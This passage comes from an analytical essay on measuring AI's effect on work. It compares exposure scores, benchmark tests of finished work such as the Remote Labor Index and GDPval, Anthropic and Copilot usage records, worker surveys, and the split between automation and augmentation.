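Chopra and colleagues checked their method against Anthropic's data on Claude use by state. They sorted the states into three tiers by Claude use and again by a narrower index, which covers only computing and technology jobs and amounts to 2.2% of wage value. The tiers matched for 69% of states. This offers little support for the 11.7% estimate, because most of that comes from administrative, financial and professional work.

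McKinsey's 57% consists of 44 percentage points for "agents", its term for any machine that automates nonphysical work, and 13 for robots. McKinsey compared the skill level each kind of work requires with what existing technology can do, including technology that has worked only in a laboratory. It expects adoption to take decades in some cases and does not present the figure as a forecast of job losses.

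The 44 points roughly follow from two other numbers that Yee and colleagues give. About two-thirds of US work hours involve no physical work, and about a third of those draw on social and emotional skills that AI mostly can't replace. The rest of the nonphysical hours make up about 44% of all work hours. McKinsey seems to count almost all desk work as automatable unless it depends on dealing with people.

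Part of the gap between such estimates comes from counting different things. Imagine a company with ten data entry keyers, who earn $40,000 each, and ten managers, who earn $120,000. AI can do six of the keyers' ten tasks, which fill 80% of their day, and two of the managers' ten tasks, which fill 10% of theirs. Then AI can do:

- 40% of the tasks on the two lists,
- 45% of the hours,
- 27.5% of the work by wage value,
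- and at least half of the tasks for 50% of the workers.

The facts are the same throughout, and AI can't do anyone's entire job.

| Estimate | Figure | Share of what | What has to be true for work to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% | Jobs | A model gives the occupation a probability of computerization above 70% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 19% | Workers in occupations at least half exposed on β | AI, partly with software yet to come, halves the time for a task |
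| Chopra and colleagues | 11.7% | Wages | A digital tool exists that can perform the skill |
| Yee and colleagues | 57% | Hours | Technology has shown the ability, if only in a laboratory |

The unit does not explain most of the difference between Iceberg and McKinsey, however. Yee and colleagues also say that the more automatable nonphysical activities account for about 40% of US wages. Iceberg's 11.7% is also a share of wages and also excludes robots, but it is less than a third as large. The remaining difference comes mainly from what counts as AI being able to do something. McKinsey accepts a laboratory demonstration, while Chopra and colleagues require a product in a catalog.

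Chopra and colleagues' 11.7% figure is a share of wages, so it can't be turned directly into a number of workers. They did not compare the costs of AI and human labor, and they wrote that their index does not predict job losses. But Fortune (2025) reported that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce, and that the study had looked at jobs where AI is as cheap as human labor or cheaper.

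### Tests of finished work

Researchers can also give AI work to do and see whether the result is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as video animation, architectural design and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. Lund and colleagues report that at launch AI agents completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably.

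Thirteen months later, the best score was 41.3%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, according to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The same announcement listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. The 2023 exposure scores don't reflect this change because researchers are still using the same numbers.

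OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, is similar but uses shorter tasks. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and it has released stronger models since.

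Within about a month in the autumn of 2025, two tests comparing AI with professionals produced best scores of 48% (GDPval) and 2.5% (the Remote Labor Index). GDPval's tasks took an expert about seven hours on average and came with clear instructions and the necessary files. Remote Labor Index projects took nearly 29 hours on average, and many required several kinds of media to fit together. An agent that did most of a project well could still fail it. Neither score measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do, and each depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose.

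A success rate also isn't the same as the share of time saved, because someone has to check which results are good. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and a failed version is worthless. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first takes 10.75 hours on average, which is longer than doing the project without it. With a rate of 41.3%, it takes about 6.9 hours, a saving of 31%. That is a large saving but less than the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues required, which would take a success rate of 60% under these assumptions.

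Real savings could be larger, because a nearly finished project usually has some value. If a person could repair each failed version in five hours, the average at today's rate would be about 3.9 hours. Savings could also be smaller if errors are hard to spot or expensive to miss.

Both tests leave out much of what people do at work. Someone has already chosen each task and written it down, and the tests don't require noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing, persuading a colleague, or taking responsibility for the work a year later. The Remote Labor Index covers only work that a client could hand to a stranger over the internet, which is probably easier to separate from the rest of a job than most work is. Chopra and colleagues add that a model that does well on such tests may not change how people work until someone builds it into tools that businesses use.

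Finished work is still much better evidence of what AI can do than a rating. An AI that passes one of these tests has done the task, whereas a high exposure score means that a person or a model rated the task as one AI could speed up.

### Evidence in place of a model's guess

Yin and her coauthors object that using a language model to rate what language models can do is circular. They conclude that rerunning the old test with a newer model can't produce scores comparable with the original ones, because each model has its own biases. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, goes further in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, describing the scores as conjecture rather than measurement. OpenAI, whose researchers led the 2023 study, now says in *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* that exposure alone is "too blunt" to identify where AI may affect jobs first.

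Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, had language models label O*NET tasks by their exposure to AI without any supporting material. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, changed the label for more than 20% of tasks, though a measure of what AI can do should not depend on that setting.

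They instead have the model consult evidence first. They collected over 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, and 19,000 abstracts of academic papers. For each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs, software retrieved the most relevant articles and abstracts, and the model read them together with O*NET's information about the working conditions. The model then judged whether AI could halve the time the task takes, using a test the researchers had updated for a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. They also weighted each task by the share of work that people in the occupation say it takes up, which avoids the barber problem.

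When the model had evidence to read, changing its temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. Five human judges looked at a sample of 200 cases where the labels with and without evidence differed, and the majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70% of them. The judges were members of the research team. They did not know which label was based on evidence, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

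Under the new labels, fewer tasks need extra software than under the 2023 ratings, as one would expect now that agents can use ordinary software directly. But more tasks count as not exposed at all. Mouchel and colleagues think this is because the earlier raters, with nothing to check themselves against, were too generous in borderline cases, not because AI has become weaker.

That is plausible, but the method could also be too strict. Journalists write a lot about AI in law firms and hospitals and much less about some other workplaces, so the model may find nothing about a task that AI can do. The researchers acknowledge that news coverage is uneven. News articles also tend to describe AI that is already in use, so a model that relies on them may estimate how far AI has spread rather than what it could do.

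The same problem affects one of their main arguments for the method, that the new scores match Claude's usage records more closely. Yin and Ogut found that Claude's users are not typical of the workforce. Even with perfect usage records, a good measure of what AI could do should differ from what people do with it, most of all in occupations that have been slow to adopt it.

Tests of finished work would be better evidence for this purpose because they measure capability directly, but they cover far fewer tasks. GDPval includes 44 occupations and the Remote Labor Index includes only freelance projects, while O*NET lists nearly 19,000 tasks, many of which would be expensive to test or would require a real workplace. For most tasks, researchers will have to keep relying on ratings and update them often. An agent's success rate on freelance projects can rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than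 a year, and a score based on last year's articles would miss most of that increase.

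## How much work AI does now

Task coverage doesn't account for how long a task takes or whether Claude does it well. Some researchers have tried to fix this by weighting usage records for time, success or the kind of use. Others have asked workers whether they use AI. The two methods give very different results for some occupations. Data entry keyers rank near the top on Anthropic's weighted measures, but only about a quarter say they use generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) at work.

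### Weighting tasks by time and success

Appel and colleagues define effective AI coverage as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

effective AI coverage = Σ (wₜ × sₜ)

Here wₜ is the share of the workday spent on task *t*, and sₜ is Claude's success rate at that task. wₜ depends on how long the task takes, which comes from Anthropic's earlier work on productivity, and how often workers do it, which comes from O*NET's worker surveys. Tasks that don't appear in Claude's records add nothing.

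A hypothetical clerk has nine tasks, two of which appear in the records. Typing in documents takes half the day, and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time. Correcting errors takes a fifth of the day, and Claude succeeds at it 60% of the time. The other seven tasks take the remaining 30%. Task coverage is two out of nine, or 22%, but effective coverage is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 52%. If the same two tasks each took only 5% of the day, task coverage would still be 22%, but effective coverage would be 7%.

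Real data entry keyers resemble the first version of this clerk. Radiologists and medical transcriptionists also move up when Appel and colleagues weight their tasks. AI can't do the hands-on and administrative parts of a radiologist's job, so task coverage is low. But the covered tasks include interpreting images and writing reports, which take up most of the day, and Claude has a high success rate at both. Microbiologists move down because Claude covers half of their tasks, but not the laboratory research with specialized equipment that takes most of their time. Occupations with very high task coverage generally move down too, because Claude fails at some of their tasks or doesn't cover the longest ones.

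The result for radiologists calls for some caution because Claude estimated the success rates itself, by reading the transcripts and judging whether it had done what the user wanted. A misread scan could easily look like a success in a transcript.

People also choose what to bring to Claude, and they probably avoid requests they expect to fail. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that this could make Claude look more capable than it would be on a full range of work. Claude's average success rate was 67% on the consumer site and 49% for the API requests they studied, in which nobody could follow up or correct a mistake. Among API requests, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Adjusting for success rates lowered Appel and colleagues' estimate of how much AI could add to annual productivity growth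 from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using consumer data, and to 1.0 using API data.

Even with perfect success rates, effective coverage would not measure how much work Claude does. Once a task has enough conversations to appear in the records, the formula counts it as something Claude could do for every worker in the occupation. Our clerk would have 52% effective coverage even in an office where nobody had ever used Claude.

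### Observed exposure

In its labor market study, Anthropic tried to get closer to work that AI is actually taking over. The study's measure, observed exposure, has four steps:

1. Keep the tasks that the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues marked as feasible for a language model, with or without extra software.
2. Of those, keep the tasks that people bring to Claude often enough for work, through the chat site or the API.
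3. Count a task in full if its use is automated, and by half if its use is augmentative.
4. Average over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

If firms had fully automated our clerk's typing through the API, typing would contribute 50 points. If people used Claude only to help them correct errors, that task would contribute 10 points, half of its 20. The clerk's observed exposure would then be 60%. The measure doesn't adjust for failure, so a task that Claude often gets wrong counts as much as one it always gets right.

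Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Tasks in these occupations came up too rarely to meet the measure's minimum, but some people in them may still use AI.

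The most widely repeated comparison in the study is for computer and mathematical occupations as a group, which have an observed exposure of 33% and a theoretical exposure of 94%. The gap is real, but its size depends a good deal on how the two figures are measured, so it is only a rough measure of the work AI could do but hasn't been given. Observed exposure gives augmentation half weight, so it would reach only 47% if people used Claude for every task that counts as feasible, but always as an assistant. It also leaves out the use of ChatGPT, Copilot and other companies' tools. The 94% comes from ratings made in 2023, so it isn't a true ceiling on what AI can do now.

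Just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce earned 47% more on average than those with zero exposure. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of those with zero exposure.

As a check, Anthropic compared its measure with the BLS projections of employment from 2024 to 2034. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. Theoretical exposure alone showed no such relationship. This is mild support for the measure at best, since the projections are forecasts and the analysts may have taken AI into account for some occupations.

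The measure also can't confirm the theoretical ratings, because it uses them as a filter. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of occupations' working conditions, concludes for the same reason that a hybrid score combining theoretical feasibility with platform records is not independent evidence of adoption. Yin and Ogut add that any score built from one platform's records mixes how useful AI is for an occupation's tasks with who uses that platform. If all programmers switched from Claude to a competitor, their observed exposure would fall sharply even though they were using AI as much as before. Their remedy is to reweight the users to match the workforce and report a range rather than a single number.

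### Microsoft's score from Copilot conversations

Researchers at Microsoft built a similar measure from conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 100,000 US conversations from January to September 2024. It used another 100,000, in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, to check how well Copilot had done.

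Tomlinson and colleagues classified each conversation by what the user wanted and by what the AI did. If someone asks how to clear a paper jam, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to explain something. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activities in common. The researchers expect workers in occupations that score higher on AI actions to delegate more work to AI, and workers in occupations that score higher on user goals to keep doing the work with AI's help.

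For each occupation, they then calculated an AI applicability score:

score = Σ (covered × completion × scope × importance)

For each of an occupation's work activities, the formula multiplies coverage, completion, scope and importance, then adds up the products. Coverage is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which a language model judged that Copilot had finished the task. Scope is the share in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. A covered activity with a fifth of the weight, an 80% completion rate and a 50% scope share would add 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. The final score averages the result for user goals and the result for AI actions.

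Media and communication workers scored highest, at 0.38, followed by sales representatives in services at 0.35. Computer occupations scored 0.29, and home health aides and nursing assistants scored 0.04. Programmers lead in Anthropic's data but not here, probably largely because of who used Copilot in 2024. The scores correlated at 0.73 with the 2023 exposure ratings but only 0.13 with wages, so applicability was not confined to well-paid work.

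Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold to help rank occupations, setting it so that as few as possible would have all or none of their activities covered. A different threshold would move all the scores up or down but hardly change their order, so the score of 0.38 does not mean that AI could do 38% of the job.

During the nine months, people used Copilot for a wider range of things. The number of activities that accounted for three-quarters of user goals rose from 20 to 28, which raised the scores. Tomlinson and colleagues think new users explain the wider range, because another analysis of Copilot conversations found that individual users used it for a narrower range of things over time.

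The conversations date from before AI agents were common. In newer data, Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 49% of more than 100,000 chats in the workplace version of Copilot supported cognitive work, such as analyzing information and solving problems. This figure is a share of chats and is unrelated to Anthropic's 49%.

BLS uses both observed exposure and the Copilot score in its exposure categories, and TechInformed reports that 206 detailed occupations are in the highest category. But BLS warns that neither one directly measures whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job.

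### What workers report

The best source on workers' own use of AI is the Real-Time Population Survey, a national survey that Bick and colleagues compared with chat records. Almost 14,000 workers answered it in the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, and the average worker did 4.7 of the ten O*NET activities the survey listed for their occupation. The answers give an adoption rate for each occupation and for each task. The task rate counts the workers who say AI regularly helps them with that task.

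The survey company Qualtrics recruits the respondents from an online panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of the country. Bick and colleagues correct for this by weighting the answers to match the government's Current Population Survey on characteristics such as age, education and occupation. An earlier check found that the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use was close to one from a survey that sampled random addresses and included people without internet access. The order of occupations and tasks by adoption rate was also fairly stable from wave to wave. But respondents can report only the AI they know they are using, and some may not count an email program that suggests their next sentence, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

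In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. The average number of hours users spent with it at work each week was flat from November 2024, so the growth in use came from more people using it rather than from longer use.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow":

| Adoption rate | Occupations above it | Tasks above it |
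|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 80% | Over 40% |
| 50% | 40% | Under 3% |
| 70% | 16% | None |

Unlike Anthropic's 49%, these shares give more weight to larger occupations and more common tasks. The 80% therefore refers to occupations that together employ about 80% of workers, not to 80% of all occupations.

The two columns differ because workers in the same occupation use AI for different tasks, so a sixth of occupations have adoption rates above 70% even though no task does. Suppose everyone in an occupation does the same five tasks, and 30% of workers use AI for each task. If each worker's choices were independent across tasks, 83% would use AI for at least one. If the same 30% used it for every task, the figure would be 30%. Actual occupations are somewhere in between.

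AI adoption was highest among computer and information research scientists (87%) and information security analysts (85%), and about 80% of chief executives used it. It was lowest among animal caretakers (5%) and receptionists (8%). Among tasks, adoption was highest for reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, at about 61% each. For some tasks, such as driving trucks to work sites and collecting biological specimens from patients, nobody reported using AI.

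### How well exposure predicts adoption

Bick and colleagues also tested whether exposure scores could have predicted these rates. The best predictor, a 2021 score by Edward Felten and two colleagues, accounted for 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. It is based on how far AI can replicate the abilities an occupation requires. Of the three measures by Eloundou and colleagues, ζ accounted for 50%, β for 40% and α, which counts only what a chatbot can do without extra software, for about 5%. The researchers quote a range of 5% to 53%, which leaves out a 2018 score for machine learning that accounted for less than 1%.

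A score from before ChatGPT did best. A score can do well just by separating desk work from physical work, and that difference has changed little since 2021.

Exposure scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. Occupation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in whether people use it at work, and the best exposure scores capture about half of that.

To find where the scores fail, Bick and colleagues used each occupation's ζ score to predict its AI adoption rate. They predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but 17% did. For receptionists, they predicted 54% and found 8%. Adoption was higher than predicted in other occupations. Among people who repair computers and office machines, 76% used AI, compared with a predicted 36%. Among special education teachers, 71% did, compared with a predicted 39%.

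One possible explanation is that workers use AI for a task only if the gain outweighs the effort of learning how, the difficulty of getting permission, and any risk in putting the information into an AI system. Exposure scores estimate only the gain. Clerical workers often handle confidential records and follow fixed procedures set by someone else, so they may face greater obstacles. Repairers and teachers have more freedom to decide how they work.

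This is plausible, but the largest gaps are probably partly due to chance. The study included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and with a sample that small, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 points. Picking out the occupations with the largest gaps therefore also tends to pick out those with large sampling errors. I would not put much weight on the finding that 61% of construction equipment operators use AI, for instance.

 

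### Why colleagues differ

Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task itself accounts for about 11% of the variation in AI use, and adding age, education, race and sex raises this only to about 13%. When Bick and colleagues also account for each worker's general tendency to use AI, the share rises to 44%. Some people use AI for much of what they do, while others doing the same work hardly use it.

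They think part of this tendency comes from experience, and they tested the idea in three ways. First, among workers who used AI, those who had been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. Workers performed 4.7 tasks on average. But early users may simply be more enthusiastic about AI.

The second test was meant to avoid this problem. It uses how commonly other people use AI for a worker's other tasks, instead of the worker's own AI use in them. Someone whose job happens to include data analysis and report writing has more reason to learn AI than someone in the same broad field whose job doesn't. When a worker's AI use across their other tasks was 10 percentage points higher, their use for the task in question was 5 to 7 points higher. In the third test, which used the same method, people whose work tasks led them to use AI were also more likely to use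 it at home.

However, workers with different mixes of tasks may also differ in other ways. For example, employers of people with many data and writing tasks may be more likely to pay for AI tools and encourage staff to use them. Controlling for detailed occupations would help rule this out, but doing so left too little variation for a reliable estimate. If the researchers are right about experience, people's use of AI will deepen as they learn, even if AI stops improving.

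### A survey of Claude's users

Anthropic has also begun to survey its users. The first results, in its June 2026 report, cover about 9,700 people whose answers Anthropic linked to a sample of their Claude sessions. Anthropic asked them what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Nearly 6 in 10 chose a higher range for next year than for today, and over a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

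These respondents aren't representative of workers in general. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, so people who don't use Claude couldn't take part. Some invitees didn't answer, and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied. About 30% of the respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and 23% were managers, compared with 7% of US workers. Only 12% were women.

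Comparisons among respondents are more useful than the totals. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks that AI could do about 10 points lower than people in their first year of work. The experienced group often named judgment, knowledge of context and managing people as things AI would never be able to do. Respondents who most often handed whole tasks to Claude gave higher estimates. They may have learned what Claude can do by delegating, or they may have delegated because they already thought highly of it.

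One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. They worried more about other people's jobs, and over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing theirs.

On average, survey respondents said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests for their occupation, but less than theoretical exposure does. Anthropic notes that its survey reaches heavier users and that not everyone does every task listed for their occupation. The survey and observed exposure also measure different things, since the survey asked what AI could do and observed exposure depends on what people have used Claude for. A worker may know that AI could write a report and still write it themselves.

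### Why the measures disagree

Data entry keyers have a result on each of the main measures:

| Measure | What it estimates | Data entry keyers |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | Share of listed tasks that people bring to Claude | 22% |
| Effective AI coverage | Share of the day that Claude could complete successfully | Among the highest of any occupation |
| Observed exposure | Time-weighted share of tasks that people bring to Claude for work, with augmentation counted by half | 67% |
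| Adoption rate | Share of keyers who say they use generative AI in their jobs | 27% |

All four can be right. Claude can be good at typing in documents, and businesses can use it for that, while most of the people employed as keyers don't use it themselves. The same is true of customer service representatives. They rank second on observed exposure because Anthropic increasingly sees their main tasks in API traffic, yet Bick and colleagues found that only 30% of them used AI at work. When a company sets up an AI system to answer customers' questions, its use appears in the API records, but the representatives who used to answer those questions have no AI use of their own to report in a survey. Those who lose their jobs are no longer counted in the occupation's adoption rate.

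Surveys of workers capture AI that helps people but often miss AI that works without them, so a low adoption rate doesn't prove that an occupation is safe from AI. API records can show AI working without people, but they don't show whether a person did the work before.

Chat records also measure volume, which differs from adoption. Bick and colleagues model the number of chats about a task as the product of how common the task is, the share of people doing it who use AI, and the number of chats per use. Suppose two tasks are equally common. If 40% of workers use AI for the first and need one chat each time, while 20% use it for the second and need four, the second task will have twice as many chats but half as many AI users. Estimating productivity from adoption also requires the gain per use, which neither chat records nor adoption rates provide.

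The Real-Time Population Survey allows a rough estimate of how much work AI assists, though none of these measures gives the share of all work that AI does. Bick and colleagues report how many tasks fall into each band of adoption rates, from 0–10% upward, with common tasks counting for more. Taking the midpoint of each band gives an average of about 20%. So when a worker does one of their occupation's main tasks, there is about a one in five chance that they regularly use AI to help with it. Since fewer than half of workers use AI in their jobs, those who do must use it for roughly half of these tasks. The estimate counts a task as assisted whether AI does nearly all of it or fixes one paragraph, and it leaves out work that AI does with no worker involved.

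## Automation and augmentation in records of AI use

An employer may need fewer people for a task if AI does nearly all of it than if AI only helps with a small part, such as fixing one paragraph. Anthropic labels conversations as automation or augmentation, and these labels give some evidence of how much of a task AI is doing. They also affect the measure of observed exposure.

### Five types of conversation

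Handa and colleagues had Claude sort conversations into five types, which they then put into two groups:

| Type | What the user does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task | Asks Claude to put technical documentation into a standard format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reports back on the result | Pastes in an error message from a script, tries Claude's fix and returns with the next error | Automation |
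| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Asks for a draft marketing strategy, then asks Claude to add concrete metrics | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Writes a database query and asks whether the logic is right | Augmentation |

Most directive conversations were about writing, including business emails, though people also gave the AI geometry problems to solve. The vast majority of feedback loops involved code. Validation was the smallest type, and nearly all of it concerned translations.

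Feedback loops and task iteration can both take many messages, so the label depends on what the user adds. A programmer who pastes in error messages only relays the computer's output, while someone who asks for metrics in a marketing plan adds an idea about what the plan needs. Many conversations are harder to label. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop was a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That request is much like asking for metrics, and Claude could reasonably label such a conversation either way.

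Learning conversations count as augmentation even when Claude does what a professional would otherwise have done. Handa and colleagues found requests for advice on digestive health among them. If someone asks Claude for this advice instead of a doctor, Claude does one of the doctor's tasks, but the conversation is labeled augmentation because the patient is learning. Similarly, a translator who asks Claude to validate a translation gets help, but Claude may also have replaced a colleague who used to review the translator's work.

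The grouping can also overstate how much AI replaces workers. A technical writer who has AI format a document hands over a few minutes of work and still does the rest of the day's work. Handa and colleagues also note that automating a simple task can help a person who directs the larger piece of work.

### The split on Claude's consumer site

Anthropic has used the same five types in each report on the consumer site:

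| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The shares of augmentation and automation don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the types. The 57% to 43% split that Handa and colleagues first published appears to leave those conversations out.

Automation consists of directive conversations and feedback loops. Feedback loops fell from about 14% of conversations in January to 10% in August, perhaps partly because Claude got better at code. Appel and colleagues found that over this period the share of conversations about creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. When a program works the first time, a conversation that would have been a feedback loop is directive instead, and the automation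 total stays the same. But automation grew by 8 points overall, mostly taking share from task iteration and learning.

Automation was more common than augmentation for the first time in August, but that result depends on which model labeled the conversations. When Appel and colleagues relabeled the August conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model they had used for the previous report, automation made up 45% instead of 49%. Augmentation would then probably have remained slightly more common, since few conversations fit neither group. Directive use rose significantly with either model and across many kinds of occupation, so the increase since January is probably real.

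The fall in November is less certain because Anthropic had changed the labeling model again, and the 4-point drop in automation was the same size as the difference between the two models on the August data. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features such as file creation and memory across conversations encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. That may be true of memory, but file creation could just as easily encourage people to hand over the whole task.

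In February 2026, augmentation rose slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for digital marketers. Anthropic attributes the increase to slightly more validation and learning.

### Why people delegate

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues offered two explanations for the rise in directive use. Better models may have expanded the set of tasks that Claude can complete alone, which would put workers who do those tasks at greater risk of displacement. Or users may have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks, in which case the workers who adapt best might see more demand for their skills and higher wages.

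In the February data, experienced Claude users delegated less than new ones. PPC Land reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to have a directive conversation, 3.6 points more likely to iterate, and 3.4 points more likely to use Claude for learning. Anthropic concluded that this goes against its earlier hypothesis that sophisticated users automate more.

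Experience may not be the cause, though. Early adopters tend to be more technical, and people who got little out of Claude have probably stopped using it. Experienced users may also use Claude Code for tasks they want to delegate, which would make collaborative tasks a larger share of their chats.

The mix of users also affects the split. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with more Claude use per head delegated less, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks they brought. The automation share for all users could therefore fall if Claude gained customers in a high-use country such as Denmark, even if nobody changed how they use it. Some of the traffic may not be ordinary use. In the August 2025 sample, Utah had a much higher directive share than average, and Anthropic found signs that a notable fraction of the state's use came from coordinated abuse.

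### How the same data can show 78.7% augmentation

Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, report that 78.7% of observed AI use is augmentation. They used Anthropic's published data on 3,364 tasks but counted only directive conversations as automation, so feedback loops went into the other group:

| Type | Share | Anthropic's group | Jadhav and Danve's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 21.3% | Automation | Automation |
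| Feedback loop | 32.5% | Automation | Augmentation |
| Learning | 29.9% | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| Task iteration and validation | 16.3% | Augmentation | Augmentation |

Anthropic's grouping of the same shares gives 54% automation. Jadhav and Danve conclude that AI overwhelmingly enhances human work, but classifying a single type differently could put automation ahead.

For code, at least, Anthropic's choice to count feedback loops as automation rather than augmentation seems closer to the truth if software can easily take over the person's part. A person in a feedback loop still runs the program, notices that it fails and decides whether to continue, but agents such as Claude Code can run a program and read the error messages themselves.

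The shares are also odd. Feedback loops were 10% to 14% of conversations on the consumer site, where Jadhav and Danve's grouping would give between 57% and 70% augmentation. Averaging over tasks instead of conversations should make feedback loops rarer, because they mostly involve code, which most tasks don't. Jadhav and Danve also write that Anthropic had found augmentation ahead by roughly 4 to 1, but Anthropic's 57% to 43% is about 1.3 to 1. The 78.7% is therefore weak evidence even if one accepts the grouping.

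### Business use through the API

Businesses that connect Claude to their own software mostly delegate tasks to it. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation was the more common pattern for 97% of the tasks in the API sample, compared with 47% of tasks on the consumer site. This is to be expected when a program sends the request and passes the answer to a customer or another program, often with no one there to reply.

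In November, about three-quarters of API records still showed automation. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of the records, up 3 percentage points since August. Businesses used Claude to sort email, draft replies and schedule meetings. They also used it to build invoice-processing systems, which could take over much of a data entry keyer's typing.

The API figures probably overstate automation somewhat, because each record contains one request and one response, and Anthropic can't link it to the requests before or after. If a lawyer spends an hour revising a contract with an assistant that another company has built on Claude, the records may show a dozen separate requests, and some of them will look as if the lawyer had handed over the whole task.

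In February 2026, Anthropic found that automation in its API data had "decreased sharply". This was probably because Claude Code, which makes many small requests for each job, had come to account for a large share of the data, and not because businesses had gone back to doing the work themselves.

Switching products can lower the API's automation share even while people delegate more. Suppose that 80 out of 100 API records are automated. Programmers then move 20 coding sessions from chat, where 40% of such sessions were automated, to Claude Code, where 60% are. They are delegating more of their work, but the API's automation share falls from 80% to 77% if each session produces one API record, or to 67% if each produces ten.

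Some of the decline in automation may also come from requests that don't fit any of the five types. Anthropic says augmentation in the API data rose only slightly, so if automation fell sharply, much of the difference must have ended up in neither group. Many of an agent's requests come from the middle of a job, such as when it has read one file and must decide which to open next. No user is delegating, iterating or learning at that point, so these requests would be hard to classify. PPC Land likewise attributes the fall to how workflows are classified.

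Meanwhile, some heavily automated uses were growing, which the overall automation share does not show. Between November and February, two groups of API tasks at least doubled their share of the traffic. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was automated trading, in which Claude monitors markets and proposes investments.

### How much agents decide for themselves

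A task can be fully automated and still require few decisions. Appel and colleagues give the example of translating a paragraph into French, where the user hands over the whole task, but the original text largely determines the answer. They therefore measure AI autonomy separately, by having Claude rate how much a user leaves to its judgment on a scale from 1 to 5. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, calculations and translations had the lowest ratings. Apps, games and presentations had some of the highest, because there are many acceptable ways to make them.

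For that report, Anthropic compared Claude's autonomy in Claude Code with its autonomy in the chat product and Cowork on the same kinds of output. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets and averaged 0.37 points across all conversations. That average difference is far larger than the 0.03-point rise in average autonomy on the consumer site between November 2025 and February 2026.

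About two-thirds of the 0.37-point gap came from people delegating more when they used Claude Code for the same kinds of output. The rest came from differences in what people made with each product. Anthropic grouped Cowork, which also carries out long tasks, with chat, so the gap between Claude Code and chat alone may be larger.

The difference is clearest for blog posts. Among sessions that produced a blog post or article, the median took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but had a single human prompt in Claude Code.

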